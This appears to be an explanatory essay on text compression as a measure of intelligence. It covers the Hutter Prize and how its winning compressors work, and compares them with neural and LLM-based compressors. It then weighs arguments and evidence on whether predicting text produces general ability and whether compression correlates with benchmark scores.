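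Alexander Rhatushnyak won all four awards for enwik8, and the record fell by 17% in eleven years. The record for enwik9 fell by 5% between 2019 and September 2024. Hutter had written that he realistically expected improvements of at most 1% a year for the next 20 years or so. In July 2026, Vladimir Ivanov won €37,300 when his fx2-cmix-T cut the record by 7.5%, more than the six previous winners combined.

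The bits per byte are lower for enwik9 partly because these programs learn as they go, and a longer file gives them more to learn from. The 2019 baseline program compressed enwik9 to 0.93 bits per byte, the same figure reported that year for GPT-2 on the shorter enwik8. On enwik8 itself, GPT-2 was far ahead of the baseline program. But the baseline program could only compress, while GPT-2 could also answer some questions and continue a story. Bits per byte on Wikipedia text therefore can't be used alone to compare the general ability of very different kinds of system.

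Hutter's claims about human-level compression also depend on which of Shannon's bounds one uses. He argues that most people would call a program artificial general intelligence if it compressed enwik9 better than a human could. He puts the human level at 75 MB, or 0.6 bits per character, which is Shannon's lower bound and the less reliable of the two. At Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits, which Cover and King's players also reached, the human level would be about 163 MB. An ordinary compressor called zpaq already beats that, compressing enwik9 to 154 MB in about an hour on a laptop.

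### How the winning programs work

The winning programs descend from PAQ, a family of compressors that Mahoney started. They use context mixing, which predicts the file one bit at a time and passes each prediction to an arithmetic coder. Many small models estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1, each from a different context. One might use the last two bytes, another the current word and the one before it, and another the cell above in a table. Each keeps a record of which bits followed that context earlier in the file. Orav and Knoll (2024) list 461 models for their winning program, *fx2-cmix*.

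A mixer combines the estimates. If model i gives the next bit a probability pᵢ of being 1 and has weight wᵢ, the mixer's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

Suppose one model gives 0.9 with a weight of 0.8 and another gives 0.6 with a weight of 0.4. Then s is 1.92 and p is 0.87. After seeing the actual bit, the mixer changes each weight by

η × (bit − p) × ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)),

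where η sets the size of the steps. If η is 0.1 and the bit is 1, the weights rise to about 0.83 and 0.41. The model that was more confident in the right answer gains more.

This mixer is a one-layer neural network that adjusts its weights in the same way as pretraining. Solomonoff's mixture averages probabilities, so if two models both give 0.9, it also gives 0.9, but this mixer gives 0.99 when its weights are 1. The higher probability helps when the models have found separate evidence for the same bit. When they have used the same evidence, the mixer is overconfident, and the loss on later bits lowers its weights.

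Programs such as fx2-cmix contain many mixers and weight each model's predictions according to the context, so a model that is useful inside tables can get little weight in prose. They also include an LSTM that trains on the file as it reads, so the archive doesn't have to include the LSTM's trained weights.

Much of the work happens before any prediction. The program replaces common words with short codes from a dictionary of 44,515 words and simplifies Wikipedia's markup, which shortens the file from 1,000 MB to 934 MB. It also puts similar articles next to each other so that the models can reuse what they have just learned. To find this order, Orav and Knoll used an existing neural network to turn each article into 1,024 numbers, then reduced these to a single number per article. They sorted and grouped the articles by that number and moved some types of page by hand. The submission includes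 the order but not the network, so sorting the articles by topic adds only the size of the order to the total.

fx2-cmix also does some simple grammar. It strips endings from words and recognises types such as articles and conjunctions, then keeps several lists of recent words, some without the function words. After "the history of the city of", for example, such a list might contain only "history" and "city", which say more about what is coming than "of" does. According to Orav and Knoll, knowing the new word types allowed large improvements in compression. Their decompressor needed 65 hours and almost 10 GB of memory on a machine slow enough for the rules to allow 68 hours.

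It is hard to tell how much of this counts as understanding. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that deep understanding of meaning adds more bits to the model than it saves in the file, and that recent winners rely heavily on XML and Wikipedia's conventions. He says nobody knows whether they win by learning syntax, meaning or just formatting. The grammatical lists suggest that formatting isn't the whole explanation. But people wrote those rules, so the improvement from them partly reflects the entrants' knowledge of English.

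The first two winners of 2026 made small additions to this design. Ibrahim Marcouch and Orav submitted cmix-lex in June, and David Freelan built cmix-obias on top of it. Freelan combined 15 optimisations that made the program 76% faster, then used the time saved to run a larger LSTM. The program also includes a small correction network, trained in advance, whose weights take up 23,002 bytes. The contest therefore allows pretrained weights, as long as they save more space than they occupy.

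The T in fx2-cmix-T probably stands for Transformer. In November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* reported on a separate ranking of compressors, in which all 12 programs ahead of a 105.39 MB entry mixed a Transformer with hand-built models. At 100.4 MB, fx2-cmix-T would rank among them. If it does use a Transformer, the contest's largest improvement on enwik9 came from adding the architecture behind large language models to the older design.

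### Compressors outside the rules

That separate ranking is the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which Mahoney describes in *About the Test Data*. It uses the same file but has no limits on hardware or time. For several years its leaders were cmix, which is related to the prize winners but slower and larger, and Fabrice Bellard's *NNCP*, which trains a Transformer on the file while compressing it. Including the program, NNCP reached 107.3 MB and cmix 108.2 MB.

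The decompressor repeats the training, but *NNCP v2*, the paper on an earlier version, guarantees an identical result only if sender and receiver use the same hardware and the same software versions.

| Compressor | Total for enwik9 | Hardware | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|
| cmix-neif 2.0 | 89.35 MB | four processor cores | 49 hours |
| tufazip v2 | 105.39 MB | two Nvidia B200 graphics processors | 7.3 days |
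| NNCP v3.2 | 107.26 MB | one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics processor | 67 hours |

The figures are from Tom's Hardware. cmix-neif's 0.71 bits per byte is close to the 0.6 that Hutter's 75 MB estimate relies on, although the same doubts about markup apply. tufazip, by Tommy He of Tufa Labs, has the best result of any entry that predicts with a neural network alone. Its Transformer has 163 million weights in twelve layers. It starts with two trained layers, stored in 4.33 MB, and copies them to fill all twelve. It then learns from enwik9 as it goes.

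In its experiments, larger models helped little on a file of this size. A version with 267 million weights did slightly worse than one with 188 million, and on enwik8 the gains levelled off at about 77 million. Starting with six trained layers instead of two improved the predictions and shrank the compressed text to 99.17 MB, but the extra weights made the total larger than when the network started untrained.

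Compressors built on pretrained language models avoid most of this training because the receiver already has the model. Bellard's *ts_zip* uses a model with 169 million weights and compresses enwik8 to 13.8 MB, better than NNCP's 14.9 MB. On enwik9, NNCP does better, at 107.3 MB to ts_zip's 135.4 MB. ts_zip hardly improves on the longer file, going from 1.11 to 1.08 bits per byte, while NNCP goes from 1.19 to 0.86. A pretrained model starts with an advantage, but if its weights stay fixed, a network that keeps learning can overtake it. The ts_zip figures also exclude the model, whose weights would take 169 MB even at one byte each.

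*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combines the two approaches, pairing a pretrained model of about 135 million weights with simple predictors that learn from the file. It compresses enwik8 to 11.7 MB, or 0.94 bits per byte, which is 8% better than FineZip, an earlier system that used a model 60 times larger. The pretrained model's training data may well have included Wikipedia, so Tacconelli also tested a document published after that data ended and got 0.72 bits per byte. This shows that Nacrith compresses new text well. Tacconelli also takes it as confirmation that the gains don't come from memorisation, but this one document may simply be easier to compress than Wikipedia, so the result doesn't settle how much memorisation helped on enwik8.

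These programs are still too slow and need too many computing resources for everyday use. Haddadi and Teahan (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, after testing LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model, on text in eight languages.

### Why large language models came from elsewhere

Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav’s fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, points out that the contest's winners had been predicting the next token since 2006, long before it was fashionable. GPT-2 came more than a decade later. But none of the winners' programs became the basis of a chatbot, mainly because of the scale of the contest.

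Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 5,600 times as many as the 250 million in enwik9, at about four bytes per token. The difference in computing is even larger. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla's 70 billion weights. A processor core that does 100 billion operations a second completes about 2 × 10¹⁶ in 50 hours, so Chinchilla's training took about 30 million times as many.

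*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, gives as a further reason that the contest adds the model's size to the size of the compressed file. If a model is 1 TB larger than its rival and saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte, the saving makes up for the extra size only after 800 TB of text, so the model cannot win on a 1 GB file. The essay calls the contest elegant in theory but says it has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, apart from giving researchers two convenient test files.

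Hutter answers the point about size in his FAQ. Entrants can use a prequential code, in which the network learns from enwik9 during compression. He agrees that perplexity, the usual score for language models, measures the same thing as code length. But he objects that researchers calculate it on a separate test text and ignore the size of the model, so a huge network may do well because it has already seen the test text or something very similar. For large models, he recommends measuring compression during training or using a larger collection of text.

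This does keep trained weights from counting toward the total size, but it doesn't supply the other trillion tokens. The experiments with tufazip suggest that even with plenty of computing power, 1 GB of text isn't enough to make a large network worth training. Hutter argues that enwik9 contains about as much non-visual information as a typical adult holds, so a better learning method might need no more text than that. But the language models that turned out to be broadly capable were trained on far more.

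Hutter limits computing because he doesn't want to reward whoever can spend most, and he worries about people who can't afford better machines. One successful entrant told him that he had to cycle 7 or 8 km to reach a computer with enough memory, and usually tested his program on the first 5 MB of the file. Hutter expects good ideas to be demonstrable in 100 hours as well as in 10,000. He also considered penalizing running time instead of limiting it, but under Levin's rule of one bit per doubling of time, the penalty for a program that runs for a month would be only 21 bits more than for one that runs for a second.

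He excludes graphics processors because they favour methods that do the same operation on many numbers at once. His example is sparse networks, in which most connections are missing. They seemed to work better than dense ones but gained little from graphics processors until manufacturers added support for them. In another award notice, *Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix Wins 7950€ Hutter Prize Award!*, Bowery (2024) similarly argues that using a single general-purpose processor frees research from the "Hardware Lottery", in which ideas succeed because they suit the available chips. This is a convincing reason to hold such a contest, but the restriction also means that the contest couldn't show what happens when someone trains a simple network on a vast amount of text with thousands of graphics processors.

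*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes to remove the penalty for size and prevent cheating by testing on text that doesn't exist yet. Entrants would submit a frozen model, and the organisers would score its predictions of the next month's or year's changes to Wikipedia. Each entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions, so that only improvements on them would count. The drawback is that scores from different years would come from different texts, whereas enwik9 has stayed the same since 2006.

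OpenAI tried a different compromise in its Parameter Golf contest, reviewed in *What Parameter Golf taught us*. Entrants built the best small language model they could, and it was scored in bits per byte. A participant's account, leon2k2k2k's *Parameter Golf*, reports that the best score fell from 1.2244 to 1.0565 in six weeks. OpenAI's highlights include an entry that scored each piece of a document before training on it and started afresh with the next document, much as Hutter recommends for large networks.

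## Why predicting text might require general ability

The programs that won the Hutter Prize predict Wikipedia well and can do little else, whereas language models trained on far more text picked up many abilities that nobody had set out to teach them. One argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Text comes from people and other processes that have a structure of their own.
2. Once a model has learned spelling and grammar, the loss it can still avoid lies in facts, reasoning and people's intentions.
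3. Training lowers the loss by whatever means are cheapest for the network.
4. With enough text and a large enough network, the cheapest means is to model whatever produced the text.

If all four premises are true, a good enough predictor of text contains a model of people and of the world they write about, which would be useful for much more than prediction. Few people dispute that text has structured sources, but the other premises need evidence.

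### The loss that remains after grammar

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written in response to OpenAI's GPT-3, gives rough figures for how the loss might fall as a model learns English.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so all bytes are equally likely |
| about 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
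| just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| about 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and genres, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |
| about 0.7 | As much as people know, on the essay's estimate |

Harder skills reduce a model's average surprise by smaller amounts. The essay gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't connect names with pronouns, and gives "he" and "she" a probability of 1/2 each, has 1 bit of surprise at "she". Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that adds 0.014 bits per character, and it adds much less in text where the problem seldom comes up. Describing someone in a story as alive and then as dead ten sentences later adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. The essay concludes that the last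 bits take the most intelligence to remove.

It adds that if a model predicted every string as well as a person could, it would be hard to deny that the model understood the text. This condition is much stronger than beating people's average loss, which even small language models did in the comparison in the previous section.

Much of the remaining loss also has nothing to do with reasoning. A ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits to encode if every digit is equally likely. If the number appears on 100 web pages, a model that memorises it saves about 3,300 bits, as many as it would save by getting 3,300 pronouns like Janelle's right. Reasoning and memorising facts therefore both lower the loss, and they draw on the same limited capacity in the network.

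### Tasks that occur in ordinary text

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, gave an early version of the argument. A general system needs to model

p(output | input, task),

because the right output for a sentence depends on whether someone wants it translated or summarised. In text, all three can be words. The researchers found web pages that quoted a French sentence, continued with "which translates as", and then gave the English. A model that knows French will have a lower loss on the English words, so they speculated that a large enough model would learn to carry out such tasks in order to predict the text better.

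Radford and colleagues supported this with an argument about loss. A program that learns only to translate minimises the loss on the translated words, while a language model minimises the loss on those words plus all the others. Probabilities that are exactly right everywhere minimise both, so the two objectives have the same global minimum. But no real model reaches that minimum, and a model that falls short of it can lower its total loss without getting better at translation. They acknowledge that the problem is then whether training can reach the minimum in practice. In preliminary experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

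GPT-2 showed that a model can acquire some of these abilities before its prediction error is near the minimum. It was trained on 40 GB of text from about 8 million web pages, and more training could still have improved its predictions. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100. This matched or beat three of four earlier systems, which were trained on more than 127,000 examples that GPT-2 never used.

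### The last page of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, one of GPT-2's developers and later OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in a conversation with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. According to the transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and announces that the criminal's name comes next. To predict the next word, a reader has to work out who committed the crime.

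If a detective novel has eight equally likely suspects, the culprit's name carries 3 bits of surprise for a reader who hasn't followed the plot and almost none for one who has solved the case. Over a novel of 100,000 words, solving the case saves about 0.00003 bits per word. A model can also get part of that saving without solving the case, by learning that the culprit in such novels is rarely the most obvious suspect. Reasoning can therefore lower the loss, but training rewards it only slightly in any one book.

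Sutskever called text "a projection of the world". He answered the objection that much of the world never gets written down by arguing that even visual information gets into text slowly, and that a network is trained on enough text to learn it. Models trained without images could still identify red as more similar to orange than to blue. People hear only about a billion words in a lifetime, so they depend more on their eyes.

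### Whether human ability is a ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model that learns to predict people could become more capable than they are, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8,051, 83, 97". The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A predictor that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, a scientist learns the result of an experiment by running it, while a predictor has to infer the result from the description of the method. People also spend hours writing passages that a model has to predict one token at a time. A model that predicts which mistakes someone will make needn't be prone to those mistakes itself.

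These examples show that the loss can keep falling after a model reaches human ability, but not that training will lower it that far. Factoring the product of large primes is so hard that a predictor may have no practical way to avoid the loss from failing to predict the factors.

Reviews below the post criticise its stronger claim that the training task is harder than being a human. One objection is that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. Another is that the task of being human has no ceiling either, because people could always get better at predicting things and achieving their goals. Defenders reply that the post is only about the direction in which training pushes a model, and that training still rewards improvement once the model has reached human level. This is correct, and it refutes the claim that models trained on human text must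 stop at human ability, but it doesn't establish that they will exceed it.

Sutskever went further in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, suggesting that one could ask a good enough model what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do. The model might be able to extrapolate from what it has learned about how people's characteristics lead to their behaviour. This is a conjecture, because the training text contains nothing by such a person that could correct a bad extrapolation.

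### Compressing two datasets together

Sutskever gave a more mathematical argument in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. When every training example comes with the right answer, results like the Occam bound explain why a model that does well in training also does well on new examples. He found learning without answers more mysterious, because researchers train a model for one objective and hope it does well at another.

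His explanation begins with two files. X is the unlabelled data, such as a large body of text, and Y is the data for the task one cares about. Let C be the length of a file after compression by a very good compressor. Then

C(X) + C(Y) − C(X and Y together)

is the number of bits saved by compressing the files together, which measures the structure they share.

Suppose X contains a million product reviews, and Y says whether each of the first 1,000 is favourable. If half of them are, Y takes 1,000 bits by itself. A compressor that has processed X may have learned that the reviews fall into two groups with different vocabularies. A few labels are then enough to identify the favourable group. If the compressor predicts each remaining label with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, the labels take about 470 bits, so the shared structure saves about 530. OpenAI found something similar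 before GPT-1, when a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive.

Sutskever measures success by regret, the number of bits a method loses compared with the best possible use of X. Low regret doesn't guarantee that X helps. If X is random, it contains nothing useful to learn, so a method that learns nothing from it has no regret. The ideal method compresses Y to K(Y | X) bits, the length of the shortest program that prints Y given X. By the same simulation argument as for Solomonoff's predictor, no computable method can beat this by more than the length of its own program. Sutskever adds that compressing X and Y together works about as well for predicting Y, which matters because networks are good at fitting large datasets but can't easily take in a whole dataset as context.

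Sutskever then extends the argument from ideal compressors to neural networks. A network can carry out small programs, so he regards training as a search through programs and larger networks as closer to the ideal compressor. This step is an analogy, and Yudkowsky's example of primes shows where it can fail. If X lists the products and Y the factors, a short program can compute Y by trying every possible divisor, so K(Y | X) is tiny. But a learner with limited time may gain nothing from X when predicting Y.

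Sutskever said that the theory still needs a lot of hand-waving, and that one can explain how GPT models learn from examples in their input without mentioning compression, since a repeating pattern in a document will probably continue. He therefore offered evidence from images. In 2020, OpenAI trained Transformers to predict the next pixel. The better they predicted, the better a simple classifier could recognise objects from their internal activity. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they nearly matched the best methods of the time that learned without labels. This supports the claim that prediction can extract features useful for another task, at least when that task is recognising objects in pictures.

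### A skill worth five bits

A rare skill hardly changes a model's average loss, but it can still save many bits in total. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a model that can add needs 5 fewer bits for each answer than a model that can't. Its average loss is then only 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.000005 bits per token lower. But a trillion tokens contain a million such answers, so it saves 5 million bits in total.

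A program for adding numbers might take a few thousand bits in an ordinary programming language. Suppose a network needs 10,000 weights for it, or 160,000 bits at 16 bits each. The skill still saves about 30 times as much as it costs. In general, a skill shortens the total description if

f × s × T > c,

where f is the share of tokens that need the skill, s is the number of bits saved on each, T is the number of tokens and c is the cost of describing the skill. With these numbers, adding pays for itself if at least one token in about 31 million is the answer to a sum. With a thousand times less text, the saving would be 5,000 bits and adding would no longer be worth its cost. This is one reason why scale matters to the argument.

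A table of answers might take fewer bits than a method for working them out. There are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and storing their sums at about 7.5 bits each takes 61,000 bits, less than half of what the network's method takes. For three-digit numbers, there are 810,000 pairs, and the table would take almost 9 million bits, more than it could save. *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes the same point without these figures. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method takes, but it can't memorise every sum on the internet. With enough examples, the simplest model that predicts them is one that does arithmetic.

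Pretraining doesn't minimise this total directly, because log loss doesn't count the weights. Pretraining still favours a general method if the network sees each text only once, since a memorised answer can't help the first time a sum appears. But as in any prequential code, the skill shortens the code only after the model has learned it, and learning may be slow. A training step on 4 million tokens would include about four sums, and their effect on the weights could be lost among the effects of millions of other tokens.

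The saving is also hard to detect in the average loss. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a critic of the optimistic view imagines that the abilities people care about lie in a final part of the loss, too small to distinguish from sampling noise without a far larger test set. Suppose that two models' losses on a token differ randomly by about 0.1 bits for unrelated reasons. Over N tokens, these differences total about 0.1 × √N bits, while the ability to add numbers saves 0.000005 × N bits. The saving is twice the noise only after 1.6 billion tokens, but a test of a hundred sums would reveal the difference. Someone who knows only the average loss, however, can't tell which abilities the next improvement will bring, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* admits that nobody could predict this for GPT-3's successors.

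Studies of how language models do arithmetic suggest that there are other methods besides looking up answers in a table and following the procedure taught in school. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked inside several models and found many units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range or an answer with a certain last digit. No single unit is reliable, but together they usually favour the right answer. So the method that needs the least capacity in a network may be a collection of rules of thumb, which covers more cases than a table but can fail on unusual ones.

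### Board positions in games

Researchers can't tell how a network does a task just from knowing what it was trained to do, so they have to look inside it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that dismissing language models as mere next-token predictors confuses levels, because people are in the same sense predictors of what they will perceive next.

Board games make this easier, because researchers know exactly what produced the text. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move has to trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small Transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network wasn't given the rules or a picture of the board. The move it rated most likely was illegal about 0.01% of the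 time. The researchers also trained it without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves. When they tested it on those games, the rate was still 0.02%, so it couldn't have been relying on memorised games.

The researchers next trained a second, much smaller network to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time when it read from a network that hadn't learned the game. Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so they also changed the first network's internal activity until it represented a different board. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the new board, even for positions that can't arise in a real game. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler representation of the board in the network,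 based on whether a disc belongs to the player about to move instead of whether it is black or white.

Adam Karvonen trained a model with 50 million weights on written records of chess games between people. In 2024 he reported that he could read the contents of about 99% of squares from the model's internal activity. This activity also contained an estimate of how strong the players were, which helps with prediction because weak and strong players choose different moves. Strengthening this signal made the model win up to 2.6 times as often. A model of text would benefit in the same way from estimating who wrote a passage and how much they knew.

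These are the clearest cases in which training on prediction alone produced a model of the source. But Othello with random moves is an unusually favourable case, because the board fully determines which moves are legal and the supply of games was almost unlimited. When Li and colleagues trained on about 140,000 championship games instead, the network's preferred move was illegal about 5% of the time, and the board was harder to read from the network's internal state. Ordinary text offers many more shortcuts for prediction than a list of legal moves does.

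In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by their answers included streets that couldn't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Queloz and Beckmann point out that people take this kind of brittleness as evidence against understanding, because someone who understands a subject should be able to cope when conditions change.

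### Orbits without gravitation

In 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planets also discovers why they move as they do. They trained a Transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict later positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to give the force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

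m₁ m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had organised its knowledge around this law, a few examples should have been enough for it to give the right forces elsewhere. Instead, the formula that best described its answers was a meaningless combination of functions, and the formula changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

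In the same study, researchers taught new tasks to a network trained on Othello. The network tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. It had kept the information it needed to predict the next move and relied less on the rest of the position.

One reply is that predicting the planets' positions didn't require Newton's law. A few points on an orbit determine its shape, and the shape determines the later positions. Kepler's laws, the earlier example of compression with understanding, predict the planets' positions without a law of gravitation. The training task didn't require the network to represent forces, so its failure to do so is not surprising.

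The design of the network matters too. In 2026, Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that a Transformer could learn orbits in two ways. It fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when given a long record of earlier positions, but developed an internal representation of the force when given only the most recent ones. The easiest method therefore depends on what information the network has and what it can easily compute.

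These replies defend a narrower version of the argument, in which modelling the source helps prediction only in the respects that affect the text. A network that also had to predict physics textbooks, engineering reports and the answers to exam questions would meet forces in many forms, and a single law would help it compress all of them. This is the best reason to expect more from varied text than from lists of positions, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will connect what it learns from different kinds of text. Vafa and colleagues gave a version of the force test to several large language models of the time, and these models didn't apply Newton's law to the data either, although they could state it if asked. In a later interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever himself said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

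### Errors that follow the probability of the answer

If training to predict text shaped a model's abilities, it should have shaped its mistakes too. Tom McCoy and colleagues tested this in 2023 with tasks in which the right answer doesn't depend on how common it is. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding method is the same in both cases.

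How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which is no harder but rarely needed.

A predictor that is unsure of its own calculation should favour likely answers. Suppose a model's decoding favours the correct word over another by 20 to 1, but the other word is 100 times as common in that position. The combined odds are 1 to 5, which gives the correct word a probability of only 1/6. If the decoding had favoured the correct word by 10,000 to 1, its probability would have been about 99%. A model that could decode the cipher reliably would therefore show almost no preference for common words. GPT-4's errors show that it had learned the cipher only roughly, but they don't show that prediction prevents a model from learning it properly.

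McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model trained further to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It did much better, especially on uncommon versions of the tasks, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the correct answer was. On shift ciphers, it decoded 92% of the most likely messages correctly but only 47% of the least likely, and it needed more reasoning steps for the unlikely ones. Writing out the steps lets a model apply a method letter by letter, although it still has to predict each step. Both models are now several generations old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

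The direction of the errors fits the arithmetic example. People often use a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places to hide jokes and spoilers on the internet, while most other shifts are rare. A decoder for that one shift saves bits often, but extending it to all 25 shifts saves few more. A network that learns whatever saves the most bits will tend to learn the common case first, and may need far more text, or a different kind of training, to learn the general rule.

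## Whether better compression goes with better performance

If learning to predict text produces general ability, language models that predict text better should also do better on tests of other things. Such a correlation would support the thesis that compression measures intelligence. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for it in 31 public language models.

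The models have between 1.3 and 72 billion weights and came out in 2023 or early 2024. Newer models have since replaced them. Nineteen are general-purpose models, nine specialise in code and three in mathematics. All are base models, because post-training fits a model to questions and answers, and it then no longer compresses arbitrary text well. The researchers used average scores on 12 benchmarks as a stand-in for intelligence and paired each group of benchmarks with a similar kind of text.

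| Area | Benchmarks | Text to compress | Correlation | Typical error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 5 | 131 million characters of web pages from Common Crawl | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Coding | 3 | 98 million characters of code from GitHub, mainly Python | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | 4 | 101 million characters of mathematics papers from arXiv | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

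The correlations between score and bits per character are negative because models that need fewer bits tend to score higher. A correlation of −1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. The average correlation across all three areas is −0.93. For knowledge and common sense, a model that needs 0.01 fewer bits per character scores about 1.4 points higher.

Each model could use only the preceding 1,900 tokens, which is enough for any of the benchmark questions. A longer context would have improved some models' compression without helping them on short questions. The text dates from June to October 2023, so the older models are unlikely to have trained on it, but later ones may have. Jamba, released in March 2024, scored 35 on coding, although the line predicts about 43 from how well it compressed the code. Training on some of that code could explain the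 gap, but so could many other things.

### Contaminated benchmarks and question formats

A model's training data may also include the benchmark questions, which would raise its scores without making it more capable. To check for this, Huang and colleagues examined the 20% of tokens in each question to which a model assigned the lowest probabilities. If even these probabilities are fairly high, the question was probably in the training data. The three Qwen models, from 2023, assigned unusually high probabilities to these tokens on two mathematics benchmarks. They had probably been trained on practice questions from both benchmarks and on test questions from one.

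The researchers left Qwen out when calculating the correlation for mathematics, which is reasonable because the check doesn't depend on whether a model fits the line. But the exclusion does make a difference. Qwen-7B and Yi-6B, both from 2023, compress the mathematics papers equally well, but Qwen-7B scores 35 and Yi-6B scores 28. The DeepSeek-Coder models of 2023 scored better at coding than the line predicts. The researchers suspect this is because of private training data that resembles the benchmarks, but they couldn't check and kept the models in.

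The correlation with compression also depends on the question format. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, a model is normally given four options and has to answer with a letter. Huang and colleagues instead showed only the question and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. The correlation was markedly weaker in the normal format. The Qwen and Yi models scored nearly 20 points higher in that format on average, while Falcon-7B, from 2023, scored 14 points lower, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

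Huang and colleagues think the gains show that some models had been trained on multiple-choice questions. But handling an unfamiliar format is also an ability, and Falcon-7B seems to have lacked it. The linear relationship therefore holds best when the test resembles ordinary text prediction, and comparing the probabilities of possible answers resembles it closely.

### Which text to compress

Huang and colleagues also tested whether compression of one kind of text predicted scores in a different domain. Compression of web pages predicted mathematics scores less well than compression of mathematics papers did, and compression of code predicted knowledge and common sense scores poorly. For MMLU, a closer match strengthened the correlation, from −0.89 with web pages to −0.93 with textbooks. When models had to solve mathematics problems by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and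 mathematics papers predicted their scores better than compression of either alone.

This counts against using compression of one standard text, such as Wikipedia, as a measure of general intelligence. It fits the narrower claim that models that predict a certain kind of text well tend to do well on tasks involving the same kind of content. For example, a model that specialises in code can predict programs very well without knowing much history.

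The amount of text matters less than the kind. The correlation between compression and benchmark scores for knowledge and common sense stopped improving at about 3 million characters. Drawing a different sample of web pages changed a model's result by only about 0.002 bits per character, equivalent to about 0.3 points on the benchmarks. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend compression as a practical way to evaluate models, since anyone can replace the text with newer text that no model has seen.

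### Size and training data

Larger models usually compress better and score higher, and so do models trained on more or better data. Newer models tend to have both advantages. The correlation could therefore arise even if compression had no influence on the scores.

The table uses the results that Huang and colleagues list for each model to show how much of the variation in scores is explained by size group alone and by bits per character alone. They sort the models into four size groups, with up to 7, 13 to 15, 30 to 40, and 50 to 72 billion weights. The mathematics figures leave out Qwen.

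| Area | Size group | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 88% | 87% |
| Coding | 15% | 88% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 91% |

For knowledge and common sense, a model's size group predicts its score as well as compression does. The correlation between compression and score weakens from −0.935 across all models to about −0.58 among models in the same size group. Without Mistral-7B, a 2023 model that did unusually well for its size, it weakens further to about −0.43. Part of this weakening is unavoidable, because models of similar size differ less and noise then matters more. But the −0.935 correlation comes mainly from comparing small models with large ones.

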